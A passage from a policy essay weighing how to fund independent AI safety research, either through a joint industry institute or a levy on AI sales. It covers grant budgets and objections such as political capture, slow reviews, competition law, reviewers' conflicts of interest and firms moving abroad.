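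The joint institute could fund about 38 projects a year, at the Alignment Project's average per project, if it spent 57 percent of its budget on studies, as the Health Effects Institute recently did in its core programme. The levy-funded body could fund about 100 if it spent 60 percent on grants. It should spend much of the rest on computing power and on independent teams to repeat a random share of the finished studies.

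### Objections

Political capture is the most serious objection to the levy, because a government that can compel payment can also interfere with spending. The American institute for testing AI opened in 2023, and by Wallsten's account the government had completely changed its purpose by June 2025. The Commerce Secretary described the institute's earlier mission as censorship. A levy would have protected the institute's income but not its mission. Appointing people from outside government and fixing the research share in law would make such a change slower and more visible, but could not prevent it, because Congress can repeal its own laws.

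A government may also become too friendly to an industry that pays it. In Leddy's report, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to Sanders's plan on the grounds that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. The objection is weaker against a levy with a fixed budget, because neither the government nor the research body would gain when the companies' sales rose.

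Either design could be as slow as the Health Effects Institute. Much of the delay comes from finding researchers, negotiating contracts and obtaining data. Both bodies could do this in advance by approving several teams each year and agreeing on their access before anyone knew what they would need to investigate. A tenth of the budget could pay for urgent studies, with a decision within 30 days and full review afterwards. Research on training methods can go more slowly, because developers often use similar methods for several generations of models.

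Competition law is a problem mainly for voluntary arrangements, because a levy does not require companies to agree on anything. When rival companies pool money and agree on common tests, they could also agree to delay a product or make the tests too expensive for smaller rivals. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would reduce this risk. The joint institute should also admit any developer on the same terms and bar companies from discussing prices or release dates at its meetings.

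The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research website named more than 1,000 people the company had funded, but a search returned only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. Because one figure counts people and the other counts publications, the comparison does not measure how many researchers failed to disclose funding, but it suggests that readers often cannot tell who has industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that some academics with substantial funding from a company had reviewed or edited research relevant to that company.

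The rules should bar reviewers who own shares in a developer, work for one or are negotiating a job with one, and everyone else's past funding should be published. Barring anyone who had ever taken AI money would exclude too many capable people. Statisticians, security researchers and experts on other dangerous technologies could judge many proposals without having worked in AI safety. Wallsten's plan for visiting scholars would also help, because professors could join for three to six months without giving up their permanent posts. The pay he proposes for senior staff, $200,000 to $300,000 including benefits, is less than industry offers, so some of the best candidates would still go to the developers.

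Finally, a levy on domestic sales gives companies little reason to leave the country, since moving a headquarters or a data centre abroad would not change what they owe. A developer with $10 billion in American sales would have to give up those customers to avoid paying about $15 million. A threat to leave is more credible against the joint institute, which needs the companies' consent, and against a charge on training compute, which a company could escape by training its next model in another country.
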